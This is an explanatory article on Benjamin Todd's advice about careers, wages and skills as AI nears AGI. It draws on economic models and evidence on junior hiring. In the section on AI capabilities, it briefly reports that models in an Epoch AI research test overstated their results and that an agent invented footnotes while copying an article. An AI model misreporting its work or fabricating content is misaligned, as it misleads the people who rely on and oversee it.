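# Benjamin Todd and 80,000 Hours on careers and skills as AI approaches AGI

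## The wage forecast behind the advice

Benjamin Todd co-founded 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that researches how people can do good with their careers and advises them. It is named after the number of hours in an average career. The organisation now gives priority to the risks of advanced AI, but Todd also writes for people worried that AI will take their job. He addressed that worry in June 2025 in 80,000 Hours' *How not to lose your job to AI* and revised the argument in 2026 for *How to get good at something useful*, a chapter of the organisation's career guide. In May 2026 he published a book, also called *80,000 Hours*, and discussed it on the organisation's podcast.

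Todd expects automation to raise average wages for some years, because it makes the world richer and increases the value of work that machines cannot do. After that, he thinks wages may collapse. He therefore advises people to keep moving into the skills that AI makes more valuable, and to save some money in case wages do collapse.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do nearly every economically valuable task about as well as people can. Under partial automation, machines do some of the tasks in a job or an economy, and people are still needed for the rest. Under full automation, machines can do every task, so no output depends on human work. A bottleneck is a task that limits total output because the work around it has become cheap and plentiful. Because AGI is defined as doing "nearly" every task, a few may still need people, and much of the forecast depends on those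 few.

### Cash machines and bank tellers

Todd's main historical case is the American bank teller. When cash machines spread in the mid-1990s, newspapers expected them to put tellers out of work, and the number of tellers per branch did fall, from 21 to 13. But branches had become much cheaper to run, so banks opened many more. Total teller employment rose for two decades, and tellers spent their time talking to customers instead of counting money. Employment peaked in 2008, and Todd attributes the decline since then mainly to online banking, which lets customers bypass the branch.

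A drop from 21 to 13 is a cut of 38%, so if those averages hold across all branches, the number of branches had to grow by more than 60% for total employment to rise. The explanation therefore depends heavily on why banks opened so many. Todd gives one reason, which is that branches became cheaper to run. But in the same years, American law was also making it easier to open them. States had long limited where banks could open branches. Most of them relaxed the limits from the 1970s onwards, and the Riegle-Neal Act of 1994 opened the way to branching across state lines. Banks therefore had a reason to expand even without cash machines. Neither the article nor the chapter mentions this, and the national totals that Todd cites can't be used to work out how much of the growth came from each cause. The case shows that a job can grow while machines take over its best-known task, but it is weaker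 evidence that the machines caused the growth.

Textiles are a better example because no banking law is involved. Todd, drawing on the economist James Bessen, reports in a note to the 80,000 Hours chapter that output per worker in American cotton mills grew by about 3% a year from 1820 to 1900. Employment still rose from tens of thousands to hundreds of thousands, because so many more people bought cloth once it was cheaper. By 2011 the industry employed 16,000 people. Employment had again risen for a long time and then fallen, and the turning point would have been hard to predict.

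### Why the remaining work gains value

A small calculation shows the mechanism. It is an illustration and not Todd's own. Suppose that output Y needs two kinds of work, A, which machines can do, and H, which at first only people can do:

Y = 1 / (0.5/A + 0.5/H)

Neither kind can fully substitute for the other. Economists usually assume that the wage in a competitive market equals the extra output from one more unit of labour, so the wage here is the gain in Y from one more unit of H.

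| Stage | A | H | Output | Wage for H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Machines multiply A | 10 | 1 | 1.82 | 1.65 |
| Machines begin to supply H too | 10 | 5 | 6.67 | 0.89 |
| Machines supply both in bulk | 10 | 10 | 10.00 | 0.50 |

In the second row, human work has become the bottleneck and its wage has more than tripled. The value of one more unit of A has dropped from 0.5 to less than 0.02, and someone whose only skill is the automated one faces that same drop. With H fixed at 1, the wage can never pass 2, however large A becomes.

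Todd cites a real-world estimate of the same effect from Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends and their economics. Epoch estimated that people can do about a third of work tasks remotely, and that automating all of those tasks would multiply GDP by between two and ten. Todd expects wages for the non-remote tasks to rise by about as much.

In the last row of the table, wages have fallen a long way from their peak, but only back to where they began. The wage is still 0.5 if A and H both rise to 1,000, because multiplying every input by the same factor doesn't change what each unit contributes. For wages to fall below their starting point, some other input has to be scarce. If land earns a fifth of output and its quantity never changes, tenfold growth in both A and H cuts the wage by 37%, and thousandfold growth cuts it by three quarters.

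Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, bases his argument on this kind of scarcity. In the short run, he says, the scarce input is physical capital. Doubling the American railway network would be a huge undertaking, while the world's computing power doubles every few years, so digital workers could arrive much faster than the factories and roads that make workers productive. In the long run, he argues that the scarce inputs are land and energy, which investment cannot expand.

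### GATE and the last 1% of tasks

For the economy as a whole, Todd relies on GATE, the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, which Epoch AI released in March 2025 with an interactive version. *GATE* (2025) describes three linked modules. The first turns investment into "effective compute", or computing power adjusted for better algorithms. The second turns compute into automation. Larger training runs widen the range of tasks that AI can do, and the remaining compute runs "digital workers" on those tasks. The third combines digital workers, human workers and capital into output, some of which is reinvested in AI. The model assumes a planner who sets investment at every step to maximise a typical household's consumption over time.

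With the default settings, and leaving out a constant, the production side comes down to

Y = T^0.65 × K^0.35

where K is ordinary capital and T combines the work done on all tasks. Tasks complement one another in T much as A and H do above, though they are slightly easier to substitute. Some other defaults matter more for wages. AI can eventually do every task, and investors know this from the start. Workers whose task disappears move at once, and at no cost, to the tasks that remain. Land and natural resources have no weight at all.

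Todd describes a run in which AI can do 10% of economically important tasks in 2026 and all of them in the early 2030s. Wages rise about tenfold until around 2037, then crash to zero. They keep rising for several years after full automation becomes possible because deployment takes time.

These wage figures come from Todd's report of the interactive model's output. The *GATE* paper contains no such result, and Epoch AI lists the inability to model wages, prices and interest rates among the current version's limitations. The chart in Todd's 2025 article plots the marginal product of human workers, which would equal their wage in a competitive market, but the model does not simulate a labour market.

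Because the defaults leave out land, only a scarcity of ordinary capital can explain the crash. By the formula above, human pay drops to a tenth of its starting level only if T grows at least 700 times more than K does. That is conceivable in GATE, where chips and algorithms can improve by many powers of ten while buildings and machinery accumulate through saving. But the condition is extreme, so "zero" looks more like a result of the settings than a general finding about full automation.

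In a second run, people remain necessary for 1% of tasks, for example because the law requires them. Todd writes that wages then increase indefinitely, with everyone working on the last 1%. But his chart in the 80,000 Hours chapter shows wages climbing steeply and then leveling off at a high plateau. The illustrative formula suggests why wages would level off, and why at such a high level. If the formula is spread over many equal tasks, all workers move into the last 1% of them, and machine output on the other 99% grows without limit, then each human task has 100 times as many workers. The other tasks no longer limit output, which adds another factor of 100, so output per worker levels off at 10,000 times its starting level. With 100% automation, human labor is no longer a bottleneck, so workers lose the wage premium it gave them.

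Todd compares the 99% case to farming. Nearly everyone once farmed, but only a couple of percent of people in rich countries do today, and incomes there are around 100 times higher. The comparison works for partial automation but is little help with full automation, because people who left farming moved into work that the machines of the time could not do.

Epoch AI itself puts very little weight on these numbers. In its announcement, *GATE* (2025), the team points out that the default run immediately devotes 20% of world output to AI, nearly $20 trillion a year, and calls this unrealistic. One cause is that software in the model can replace any worker without a robot. The podcast episode *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* picked out another default result, 23% growth in world GDP in 2027. The model also leaves out shortages of training data, progress in technologies other than AI, new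 kinds of work, and the months or years of retraining. In the documentation, Epoch AI describes the results as conditional on the assumptions, not as its own forecasts, and recommends the model for its qualitative dynamics. On that advice, the rise and fall in wages is worth taking seriously, but the specific figures, "tenfold" and "2037", are not a sound basis for planning a career.

### Where other models disagree

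Todd closes the chapter by writing that automation drives down wages only when it is nearly complete. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, give a reason to doubt this. In their model, machines take over increasingly complex tasks. Each step makes the economy more productive but also pushes workers into a smaller set of remaining tasks. Past a certain threshold, human labour stops being scarce and the wage drops to what a unit of capital earns, even though some tasks still need people. Investment raises wages by making labour scarce again, so wages depend on how fast capital accumulates relative to automation.

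One of Korinek and Suh's simulations bears directly on Todd's advice. AI automates a large batch of work quickly, as it might with cognitive jobs, and leaves a long tail of harder tasks. Wages collapse early, recover once capital has caught up, and then grow with output. Someone who had planned for a golden age followed by a crash would face the crash first. Korinek and Suh also find that when workers differ in skill, a shrinking group of superstars may earn ever more while most of the workforce loses ground, even if the average wage rises.

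They are closer to Todd on the endpoint. If human tasks have a maximum complexity, full automation arrives in finite time and wages collapse. If enough very hard tasks always remain, wages can rise for ever. Wages can also keep rising if society chooses to reserve enough "nostalgic jobs", such as priest and judge, for humans.

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models an economy that has AGI and whose computing power grows without limit. Wages converge to the cost of the computing that would replace the worker, because no employer pays a person more than a machine would cost to do the same work. Computing power has other uses, so wages don't fall to zero, and on average they end up higher than before AGI. But they stop growing with the economy, and labour's share of income shrinks towards zero. Some work that isn't essential to growth, such as crafts or hospitality, stays human in this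 model, but the cost of automating it caps what it pays.

That cap is the main difference from the 99% run of GATE, in which the last 1% of tasks is off limits to machines at any price. If those tasks are merely expensive to automate, Restrepo's limit applies and the wage boom ends. In a note to the 80,000 Hours article, Todd says that a costly human bottleneck creates a strong incentive to remove it, and that people may not insist on a human judge if an AI judge is faster, cheaper and more accurate. So the 99% case depends less on what AI can do than on how firmly people keep to their laws and preferences when doing so becomes very expensive.

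Restrepo assumes that computing power can expand forever, while Barnett assumes that land and energy eventually run short. When all workers are human, starvation sets a floor under wages by shrinking the workforce. Machines that need only electricity remove that floor. Barnett guesses, without deriving the figures from a model, that there is a 1 in 3 chance of wages falling below subsistence within 20 years and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. He also thinks that faster innovation could keep wages rising for many years after AGI, and he stresses that people could live well on dividends or public support even if their wages would not feed them.

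Todd links to a note by the economist Phil Trammell that explains why such models give different results. In *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages*, Trammell (2025) defines full automation demandingly, as AI and robots being able to produce everything people like to consume, using inputs that cost less than people now earn for their part of the work. He argues that economic theory alone does little to settle whether wages would then fall, though many assume they must. In his summary, *The Ambiguous Economics of Full Automation*, he notes that standard models disagree. Asked in May 2026 about a future in which people keep a small amount of well-paid work, Todd called the idea very controversial and said, "I really don't know which is more likely."

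The first half of his forecast is therefore better supported than the second. It depends on tasks complementing each other and capital keeping pace, and it fits the history of textiles. The wage crash in the second half would require machines that can do everything, no lasting protection for human work, and some scarce resource that the machines compete for.

### Unemployment on the way

Average wages can rise even as many people lose their jobs. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Todd said that something like 10% unemployment "could be quite likely". He was responding to Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who had warned of 10–20% unemployment within five years. Todd gave no date for his own figure.

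Todd distrusts reassurance drawn from current data because the share of a job that AI can do could grow very quickly. Suppose that AI can do 0.5% of a job this year, which amounts to a few minutes of barely noticeable help a week. If that share grows eightfold each year, it reaches 4% in the second year and 32% in the third, and by the fourth AI can do nearly all of the job. Employment figures could change little until shortly before that point.

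The arithmetic is correct, but the result depends heavily on the rate. Eightfold is the top of the range Todd gives. He takes it from growth in the length of tasks AI can complete, which is different from the share of a job it can do. He mentions twofold and fourfold gains on other benchmarks. AI can do the whole job in the fifth year at the fourfold rate, but not until the ninth at the twofold rate, which leaves far more time to retrain. Steady multiplication is also hard to reconcile with his own account of bottlenecks, in which the last parts of a job are the hardest to automate.

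Unemployment also depends on how easily people change occupation. GATE's default run assumes that workers move instantly, so nobody is ever between jobs, whereas Todd's 10% requires that many people cannot move fast enough.

Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, include that friction in a model of the American economy up to 2030. They attach no probabilities to their scenarios. In the modest one, AI adds 0.1 percentage points to unemployment. In the extreme one, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. Wages are 11.5% lower in cognitive occupations than they would have been without AI, and 34% higher in all others. Office, sales, professional and management jobs employ more than half of American workers, so Todd's 10% is much nearer to the extreme scenario than to the modest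 one. Korinek and colleagues find only muted effects on the labour market so far, which fits both scenarios because they diverge almost entirely after 2027.

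## How to judge whether a skill will gain value

Todd tries to identify which skills will gain value because, even if average wages rise, someone whose main skill AI has mastered can lose out. He judges skills rather than job titles, since a job combines several skills and AI affects each differently. He starts with what a skill pays today, because a low-paid skill can grow in value for years and still pay less than a better-paid skill that is losing value.

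He then applies four tests and looks for skills that pass at least two. He set out the tests in 2025 and kept them in 80,000 Hours' 2026 guide chapter, *Which skills will be most valuable in the future?*

| Test | Economic meaning | Passes | Fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it hard for AI? | Low substitution: a machine can't easily replace the worker | Building a company | Routine translation |
| Is it needed to deploy AI? | Complementarity: better AI makes the skill more useful | Directing and checking AI agents | Bespoke tailoring |
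| Does it make things people want far more of? | High elasticity of demand: purchases rise strongly when the price falls | Taxi rides | Tax returns |
| Is it slow for others to learn? | Inelastic labour supply: higher pay attracts few new workers quickly | Data-centre electrical work | Serving in a restaurant |

### How the tests work

Todd bases the "hard for AI" test on how companies train their models. A language model learns by predicting text, mostly from the internet, so it does well at work that the internet describes in detail. No comparable data exists for physical movement. Developers then add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, receives a grade and adjusts. This works best when the grade comes immediately, as in mathematics and coding. Messy, long-horizon tasks lack clear instructions or a quick measure of success. Someone building a company, for example,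 may wait years to learn whether a decision was right. Todd therefore expects these tasks to be the hardest for AI.

Todd uses a maker of bespoke Neapolitan suits to show why a skill should complement AI. AI can't easily copy the tailor's skill, but better AI doesn't make it more useful. Todd therefore expects its value to rise only as fast as incomes in general. He expects research taste, the ability to pick problems worth solving, to gain more value because it is hard for AI and matters more as AI gets better at solving the problems it is given.

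When AI lowers the price of a kind of work, it matters how much more of it people buy (the elasticity of demand). Todd contrasts tax returns with taxis. He files one return a year, and if AI halved the cost he would still file one and spend the savings elsewhere. But when ride-hailing apps made taxis cheaper and easier to use, people took many more rides. His healthcare example is different, because he cites evidence that people spend more on health as they get richer. That is a response to income rather than price, and it helps healthcare workers whether or not AI makes them more productive.

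A server in an expensive restaurant illustrates the last test. Diners may well prefer a human, and richer people eat out more, but newcomers can learn the job quickly, which holds down pay. An electrician who specialises in data centres is harder to replace. Union electricians in Northern Virginia, where many data centres are being built, earn $59.50 an hour, 37% above the union's national average. The union credits data-centre construction for the growth in pay, but Northern Virginia is an expensive region, so the gap doesn't show how much of the premium is new.

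Automation can change how hard a job is to learn. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) compares two clerical jobs in which computers took over routine tasks. Accounting clerks became more specialised, and their wages rose 39% while their employment fell 32%. Inventory work became easier to enter, so wages fell 13% while employment rose 175%. Taxi driving changed in the same way as inventory work. By Todd's figures, ride-hailing cut drivers' pay by about 20% and tripled their number. Strong demand alone therefore doesn't protect pay, and the test has to be applied to the job as it will be after AI has automated part of it.

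Todd's rule of two out of four also lets through skills that he expects only to keep up with the economy. A tailor's craft is hard for AI and slow to learn, and a server's job is hard for AI and in growing demand. In his examples, the electrician stands out because the work is linked to AI's own expansion. Todd doesn't weight the tests, so counting how many a skill passes works as a first filter but can't rank the skills that get through.

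### Radiologists

Radiology shows how automating part of a job can either raise or lower employment. Todd cites a study that followed 14 radiologists in Vancouver and found that they spent 36.4% of their time interpreting images. They spent the rest on work such as supervising scans, performing procedures and consulting other doctors.

Suppose AI doubles the speed of reading images and changes nothing else. Work that used to take 1 hour now takes 0.636 + 0.364/2 = 0.818 hours, so output per radiologist rises by about 22%. That is close to the 20–30% Todd mentioned on the 80,000 Hours podcast. Even if AI read every image instantly, output would rise by only 57%, because the other work would take as long as before.

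The effect on radiologists' employment depends on how strongly demand for scans responds to price. Suppose the price falls in proportion to the time saved. With an elasticity of 0.3, patients and hospitals buy about 6% more scans, and employment falls by about 13%. With an elasticity of 1.5, they buy about 35% more, and employment rises by about 11%. Employment stays the same at an elasticity of exactly 1. These elasticities are assumed values that illustrate a weak and a strong response, not estimates for radiology. In practice, insurers and public health systems pay for most scans, so the people who decide how many to order may never see a lower price.

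American employment of radiologists rose from 29,530 in May 2021 to 31,960 in May 2023, according to official figures Todd cites. He also notes that training programmes offered a record number of places in 2025. This rules out the early predictions that AI would soon empty the profession. It doesn't show that AI caused the growth, and the employment figures stop before most of the recent progress in AI. The Vancouver study dates from 2013, so radiologists may divide their time differently now. *How much of your job will AI take over?* (McKay, 2026) reports that wages rise on average in occupations with automated tasks, as Todd's account would predict.

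### Why most graduates should not become plumbers

Plumbing involves complex movement in unpredictable places, and Todd thinks robots are much further from doing it than from driving. He still advises most graduates against retraining as plumbers. Plumbers' wages may grow faster than many office salaries, but they start from a lower base, and he thinks plumbing does poorly on the other three tests. His judgement is debatable on the test of how long a skill takes to learn, since plumbers, like electricians, train for years.

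As an invented example, if a $100,000 office salary falls by 3% a year and a $60,000 plumbing wage rises by 3% a year, the two meet after about 8.5 years, at roughly $77,000. The plumber's total earnings don't catch up until about year 17, even ignoring the low pay of an apprenticeship. These times depend heavily on how fast the office salary falls. If it falls by 10% a year, the two meet in under four years. The calculation also assumes that the office worker keeps the job, although unemployment is one of the main dangers for office workers in the wage forecasts above.

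If a student could go into consulting, Todd would steer them towards white-collar work that involves more social skills, management or messy problems. But for people who are truly undecided between college and a trade, he said on the podcast, the case for complex physical skills is stronger than it used to be.

That protection has a limit too. Todd's *How quickly could robots scale up?* puts the price of a humanoid robot at about $100,000 and production at perhaps 10,000 a year. Costs in some industries have fallen by about 20% with each doubling of production. At that rate, ten doublings would bring output to about 10 million robots a year and the price to about $11,000. On the Super Data Science Podcast in July 2026 (*How to Find Solid Career Ground in the AI Era*), he very roughly estimated that the world's car factories could build a billion robots a year if converted. He based this on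 weight alone and conceded that robots, especially their hands, are much more complex than cars. Both estimates assume that the robots can already do the work.

### The skills Todd favours, and what he revised

The 80,000 Hours article from 2025 sorted skills into those most likely to gain value and those with a more uncertain future. The 2026 chapter kept most of that list but moved several entries.

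| Skill | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Using AI to solve real problems | Favoured | Favoured, and the top piece of advice |
| Personal effectiveness, social skills, learning quickly | Favoured | Favoured |
| Leadership, management and strategy | Favoured | Favoured |
| Communications and taste | Favoured | Favoured |
| Getting things done in government | Favoured | Favoured |
| Operations management | Not listed | Favoured |
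| Complex physical skills | Favoured | Probably keep pace with the economy |
| Coding, applied maths and science | Uncertain | Coding ambiguous; machine learning and applied maths favoured |
| Routine white-collar work | Uncertain | Think hard before training for it |
| Visual creation | Uncertain | Think hard before training in graphic design |
| Driving and other predictable manual work | Uncertain | Driving close to automated |

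Operations management means running an organisation day to day, including hiring, finance and offices. Todd accepts that AI is automating routine administration, but he expects the parts that need judgement to remain and the number of organisations to grow. Demand at the organisations 80,000 Hours considers most impactful also influenced the decision to add this skill, so the decision rests only partly on a forecast about automation.

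The change to physical skills is smaller than the table suggests. In 2025 Todd listed them among the skills likely to gain value, but in the same article he expected jobs that need a physical presence to grow roughly in line with GDP. The chapter uses the more modest forecast for surgery, construction, policing and teaching. It still rates robot maintenance and building data centres and factories highly, because they could become bottlenecks for AI.

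Coding shows why the tests can give conflicting results. AI is especially good at it, but people could use far more software if it cost less. As a result, according to Noahpinion's *Salarymen, specialists, and small businesses*, employers who could judge software engineers on how well they wrote code in 2025 have to judge them on checking and maintaining it in 2026. Todd similarly observes that engineers who each direct several AI agents now find that reviewing code is the bottleneck, which makes that skill more valuable.

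Todd also recommends combining skills. He cites the economist David Deming, who found that jobs needing both mathematical and social skills grew by 7.2 percentage points as a share of the American workforce between 1980 and 2012. Jobs that needed mathematics but few social skills shrank by 3.3 points.

### What AI can do in late 2026

The "hard for AI" test goes out of date fastest of the four. In June 2025 Todd wrote that AI was still weak at novel conceptual insight and terrible at simple but drawn-out tasks, such as getting shelves installed in an office.

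The claim about insight is weakest in mathematics, where the 2026 chapter says AI already solves problems that most people with a PhD would struggle with. Todd's account of training explains why. A computer can check a formal proof, so mathematics suits reinforcement learning however much insight it takes. The same chapter predicts that true expertise will be among the last things AI automates, but that looks doubtful for any field in which a machine can check the expert's answers.

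AI agents have improved quickly at longer work. The Remote Labor Index tests them on complete freelance projects, such as architectural drawings, animations and web applications. *AI打工大排行* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports that the index contains 240 projects, that the median project takes a professional 11.5 hours, and that human reviewers decide whether a reasonable client would accept the result. *Import AI 464* (Clark, 2026) reports that the best score rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026.

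Even the best model in the July round failed more than four in five freelance projects. These projects come with a written brief, so they are less messy than building a company, but they are real work lasting a day or more, which Todd expected to resist AI. Projects that take people longer were not reliably harder for AI on this test, as 新智元 also notes, which counts against using length alone as a sign that work is safe from AI. Poorly defined goals may matter more than length.

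The evidence favours Todd most in research. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test in which models had to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had never seen. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 reached 2%, despite experiments costing thousands of dollars, and the models overstated their results in their write-ups. The task had a numerical score, so the models didn't fail for lack of a measure of success. But each attempt needs an expensive experiment, so feedback is much slower than it is when checking a proof.

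Epoch AI's tests of its own office work support this. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found that the best models averaged 65% on tasks such as graphic design and planning research. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that neither of these newer models met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Models can also fail at tasks that involve almost no judgement. *How close is AI to taking my job?* (Epoch AI, 2026) describes an agent that copied an article onto a publishing site in February 2026 and then invented its footnotes. Moving an article to two sites takes a person about two hours.

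Games show that such gaps may not be permanent. In May 2026, Todd used *Pokémon* as an example of a game AI plays worse than most children. By October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that the best models had gone in six months from struggling at the strategy game *Slay the Spire* to winning over 90% of runs at its base difficulty. But a board-game test in the July issue of *The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, 2026) suggested that models still struggle to learn from experience.

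AI also speeds up research that it can't yet do alone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises an investigation of Anthropic by METR, which measures AI capabilities. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's own research work probably caused most of the increase. For now this supports Todd's claim that people who direct AI researchers become more valuable. Faster progress also means that any list of AI's weaknesses goes out of date sooner.

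Todd allowed for this in his 2025 article. He warned that AI might overtake most people at messy, long-horizon work relatively soon, or that a new kind of AI might have quite different weaknesses, though he also thought AI could be decades away from doing the messiest tasks. In the July 2026 interview he added that an AI able to do any remote job could also do the work of introducing AI into companies. A skill could then stop being hard for AI and stop being needed to deploy it at almost the same time.

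### Where people may insist on a human

Some work may stay human even if AI can do it well. Todd collects several reasons for keeping a human in the loop:

- The law may require someone to take responsibility, as with chartered engineers, and in his July interview he pointed out that an AI can't own a company.
- AI makes strange mistakes, so people may want an expert to check its work.
- Doctors and lawyers control professional certification and can lobby against automation.
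- Customers may prefer a human nanny, artist or religious leader.
- Police officers and teachers need to be physically present, and people may hesitate to hand their duties to robots.
- Large organisations and governments are often slow to change.

The 2025 article also suggested that people might find work telling AI systems what humans want.

A shortage of computing power could protect other jobs for a while. If the first AGI is expensive to run, Todd expects companies to use it for valuable work such as research before they automate lower-paid jobs. Fortune (2026) reports a Yale economist's similar argument that computing power may go to problems such as fusion energy, leaving large parts of the labour market unchanged.

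Todd questions how long people's preference for humans will hold once the alternative is much cheaper. He writes that most couples would like live musicians at their wedding, but most end up playing a recording. He has also met many people who use a chatbot as their main source of talk therapy. They would value a human relationship, but the chatbot is free, always patient and available at any hour.

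Demand for human work also has to be large enough to employ everyone who wants to do it. "Even if people still want human-produced art, not everyone can be an artist," Todd writes. In 2026 he was somewhat more hopeful, citing the economist Alex Imas on "relational jobs", in which the human is part of what the customer pays for. People tend to buy more of these services as they get richer. But a skill that depends on this demand still has to pass the test that the restaurant server fails, because workers displaced from other jobs will look for the same work.

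## How to choose the next job, course or training

After using the four tests to rate skills, people still have to choose a job or course. Todd ends his 2025 article with a rough order of steps, and the first doesn't require changing jobs.

### Start in the present job

Todd's top piece of practical advice is to learn to use AI to solve real problems. Most people can begin at work, using the best models available on tasks where the result matters. Todd thinks this is also the best way to find out where AI fails. He would consider changing jobs only if another employer could teach the skill much faster.

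In the 80,000 Hours article, Todd also suggests a timetable. This week, readers should find one small new way to apply AI in the job they have or want. This month, they should choose one of the skills he favours and think of one or two steps that would help them learn it faster. This quarter, they should consider whether to make a larger change.

Todd then wants people to keep reassessing, because he doesn't think anyone can find a job that will always resist automation. He advises staying "one or two steps ahead of it" by following what AI can do and moving towards the biggest bottlenecks. Retraining can be expensive. Someone who stops work for six months in every three years to retrain loses a sixth of their earning time, so each new skill has to pay 20% more than the old one would have just to break even, before course fees. Changing fields can also waste career capital, which means the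 skills, contacts, credentials and savings that improve a person's later options. Learning on the job avoids most of these losses, which is a good reason to try it first.

### Getting past routine entry-level posts

Todd thinks graduates face a particular problem because AI is making leadership skills more valuable while removing the junior office work in which people used to learn them. Ideally, he says, a graduate would find a role that teaches leadership from the start, for example under a good mentor. Failing that, they can manage a contractor or help launch a product in whatever job they have. They can also run something of their own, such as a community project, a blog or a small business.

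For full-time work, Todd prefers small, growing organisations, because large companies divide work more finely and tend to give juniors the routine parts. He especially likes startups that apply AI to a real problem, because employees learn to deploy AI, run projects and build a business at the same time. As evidence that such companies are thriving, he cites the startup accelerator Y Combinator, which said in 2025 that 70% of its current batch focused on AI and that the batch was growing several times faster than similar startups had ten years earlier.

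Those figures describe companies that a selective accelerator had picked. They don't show how many graduates the companies hire, or what happens to employees when a company fails, as many startups do. Todd also expects AI to let small teams accomplish far more, which gives such companies a reason to stay small. A graduate with family money can treat a failed startup as a useful lesson, but someone who has dependants or needs an employer to sponsor a visa may not be able to take the risk. Side projects take free time, and they help someone get hired only if the employer accepts them as proof of ability.

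Todd accepts that some people won't be able to skip entry-level jobs. He points them to work that depends on physical skill, physical presence or social skills, such as mediation, organising events or luxury tourism. He adds that consulting firms may be an exception among large employers and keep hiring juniors, because they need to train future seniors. By the same reasoning, a traditional entry-level job is still worth taking if the employer has a clear interest in promoting the people it hires.

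### Long training and college

Todd is wary of long training, such as medicine or a PhD, because AI may change a profession before the student enters it, but he has no objection to a year or two. A longer course can still make sense for someone who expects slow AI progress, can do useful work while studying, or has no better option. It can also lead to true expertise, which he expects to become more valuable, but only for people who reach the front of their field quickly and stay there.

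An invented example shows why the length of a course matters. Suppose a student gives up $50,000 a year for six years and then earns $40,000 a year more than they otherwise would. Ignoring fees and interest, they break even 13.5 years after starting, or around 2040 if they start now. A one-year course that raises pay by only $15,000 a year breaks even in a little over four years. The longer course may still bring in more over a lifetime, but only if the extra pay lasts.

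The case against medicine is weaker than this suggests, because demand for healthcare is growing and doctors have the power to resist automation. Todd expects healthcare workers to spend less time on diagnosis and more on physical treatment, and their wages to hold steady but perhaps grow more slowly. A PhD often pays a stipend and can involve useful research from the first year, so it may be a smaller sacrifice than the example assumes.

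Todd still advises most students to finish college, because a degree makes people much more employable. But he thinks the case for dropping out is stronger than it used to be, especially at a university that bans AI tools. He usually cautions against leaving without an offer of paid work, and suggests either using summer projects to get an offer or finishing the degree faster. On the 80,000 Hours podcast in May 2026, he said young people should generally plan for AI timelines somewhat longer than the shortest ones, since they have the most to gain from a few more years of building career capital.

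### The top-heavy organisation

The advice to leapfrog is based on how Todd expects white-collar organisations to change. He thinks AI agents will take over much of the drafting, simple analysis and administration that juniors do, while a larger group of managers oversees the agents. Senior lawyers, for instance, would use AI for research, review the key decisions and discuss them with clients. Todd credits Luke Drago with the term for this process, "pyramid replacement".

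He presents this as speculation and gives several reasons why junior jobs might last. Economic growth creates new organisations, so total junior employment could hold up even if each hires fewer juniors. Juniors could also spend more time checking AI's work or explaining its advice to clients. Many organisations will be slow to adopt the tools. He thinks even entry-level wages could rise in the short run.

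The forecast combines a fall in junior jobs with a rise in management jobs, but an organisation can become top-heavy without adding managers. If a firm with 10 managers and 40 juniors cuts 10 juniors, managers rise from 20% to 25% of staff even though it has hired none. This matters to graduates because large numbers of them can leapfrog into management only if there are more management jobs.

Todd wrote in 2025 that management employment was growing rapidly, though he thought AI might eliminate some middle management jobs. Few companies were using AI agents at the time, so agents can't have caused much of that growth.

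### What has happened to young workers

The most detailed evidence on junior workers comes from the United States. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the payroll company ADP covering millions of workers up to June 2026. They sorted occupations by exposure to AI, meaning how far AI can do or assist with the work, and compared employment across age groups. They found no widespread job loss, but employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in highly exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of their peers in less-exposed ones. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

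The 19% figure compares two groups of occupations. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of young people fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three fifths. Dividing 0.89 by 1.10 gives 0.81, a gap of 19%. Nearly half of the gap therefore comes from growth in the less exposed occupations, and the figure does not mean that 19% of young workers in exposed jobs lost them. The gap opened mainly because employers hired fewer young people.

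Much of the argument over whether AI is responsible is about timing. Iscenko and Millet (2026), in the Economic Innovation Group's *Looking for the Ladder*, attributed an earlier version of the result to the sharp rise in interest rates that began in 2022. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap kept widening long after rates peaked, from 15% in the July 2025 data to 19% a year later. It also remains when they exclude technology firms or control for exposure to interest rates and remote work. The declines are concentrated in occupations where people use AI mostly to automate tasks rather than to assist with them.

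Interest rates are therefore unlikely to be the full explanation, but this doesn't establish how much AI contributed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the divergence began before generative AI was widely used, and the gap is larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys. When they adjust for changes in each firm's overall hiring, the estimates point the same way but depend more on how they set up the analysis.

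SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, offers a plausible mechanism in a brief on graduates' jobs. Junior roles often consist of routine research, analysis and writing, much of which AI can now do. But the brief cites the same payroll study as evidence of falling demand, so it shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

French evidence comes from a separate labour market. In *Generative AI*, an October 2026 Banque de France post, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues report that permanent hiring of young people has fallen more since the end of 2022 in occupations whose tasks generative AI can more easily do or assist with. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the drop at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) reports a 28% fall in junior hiring in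 office occupations and notes that jobs people can do remotely are easier to automate.

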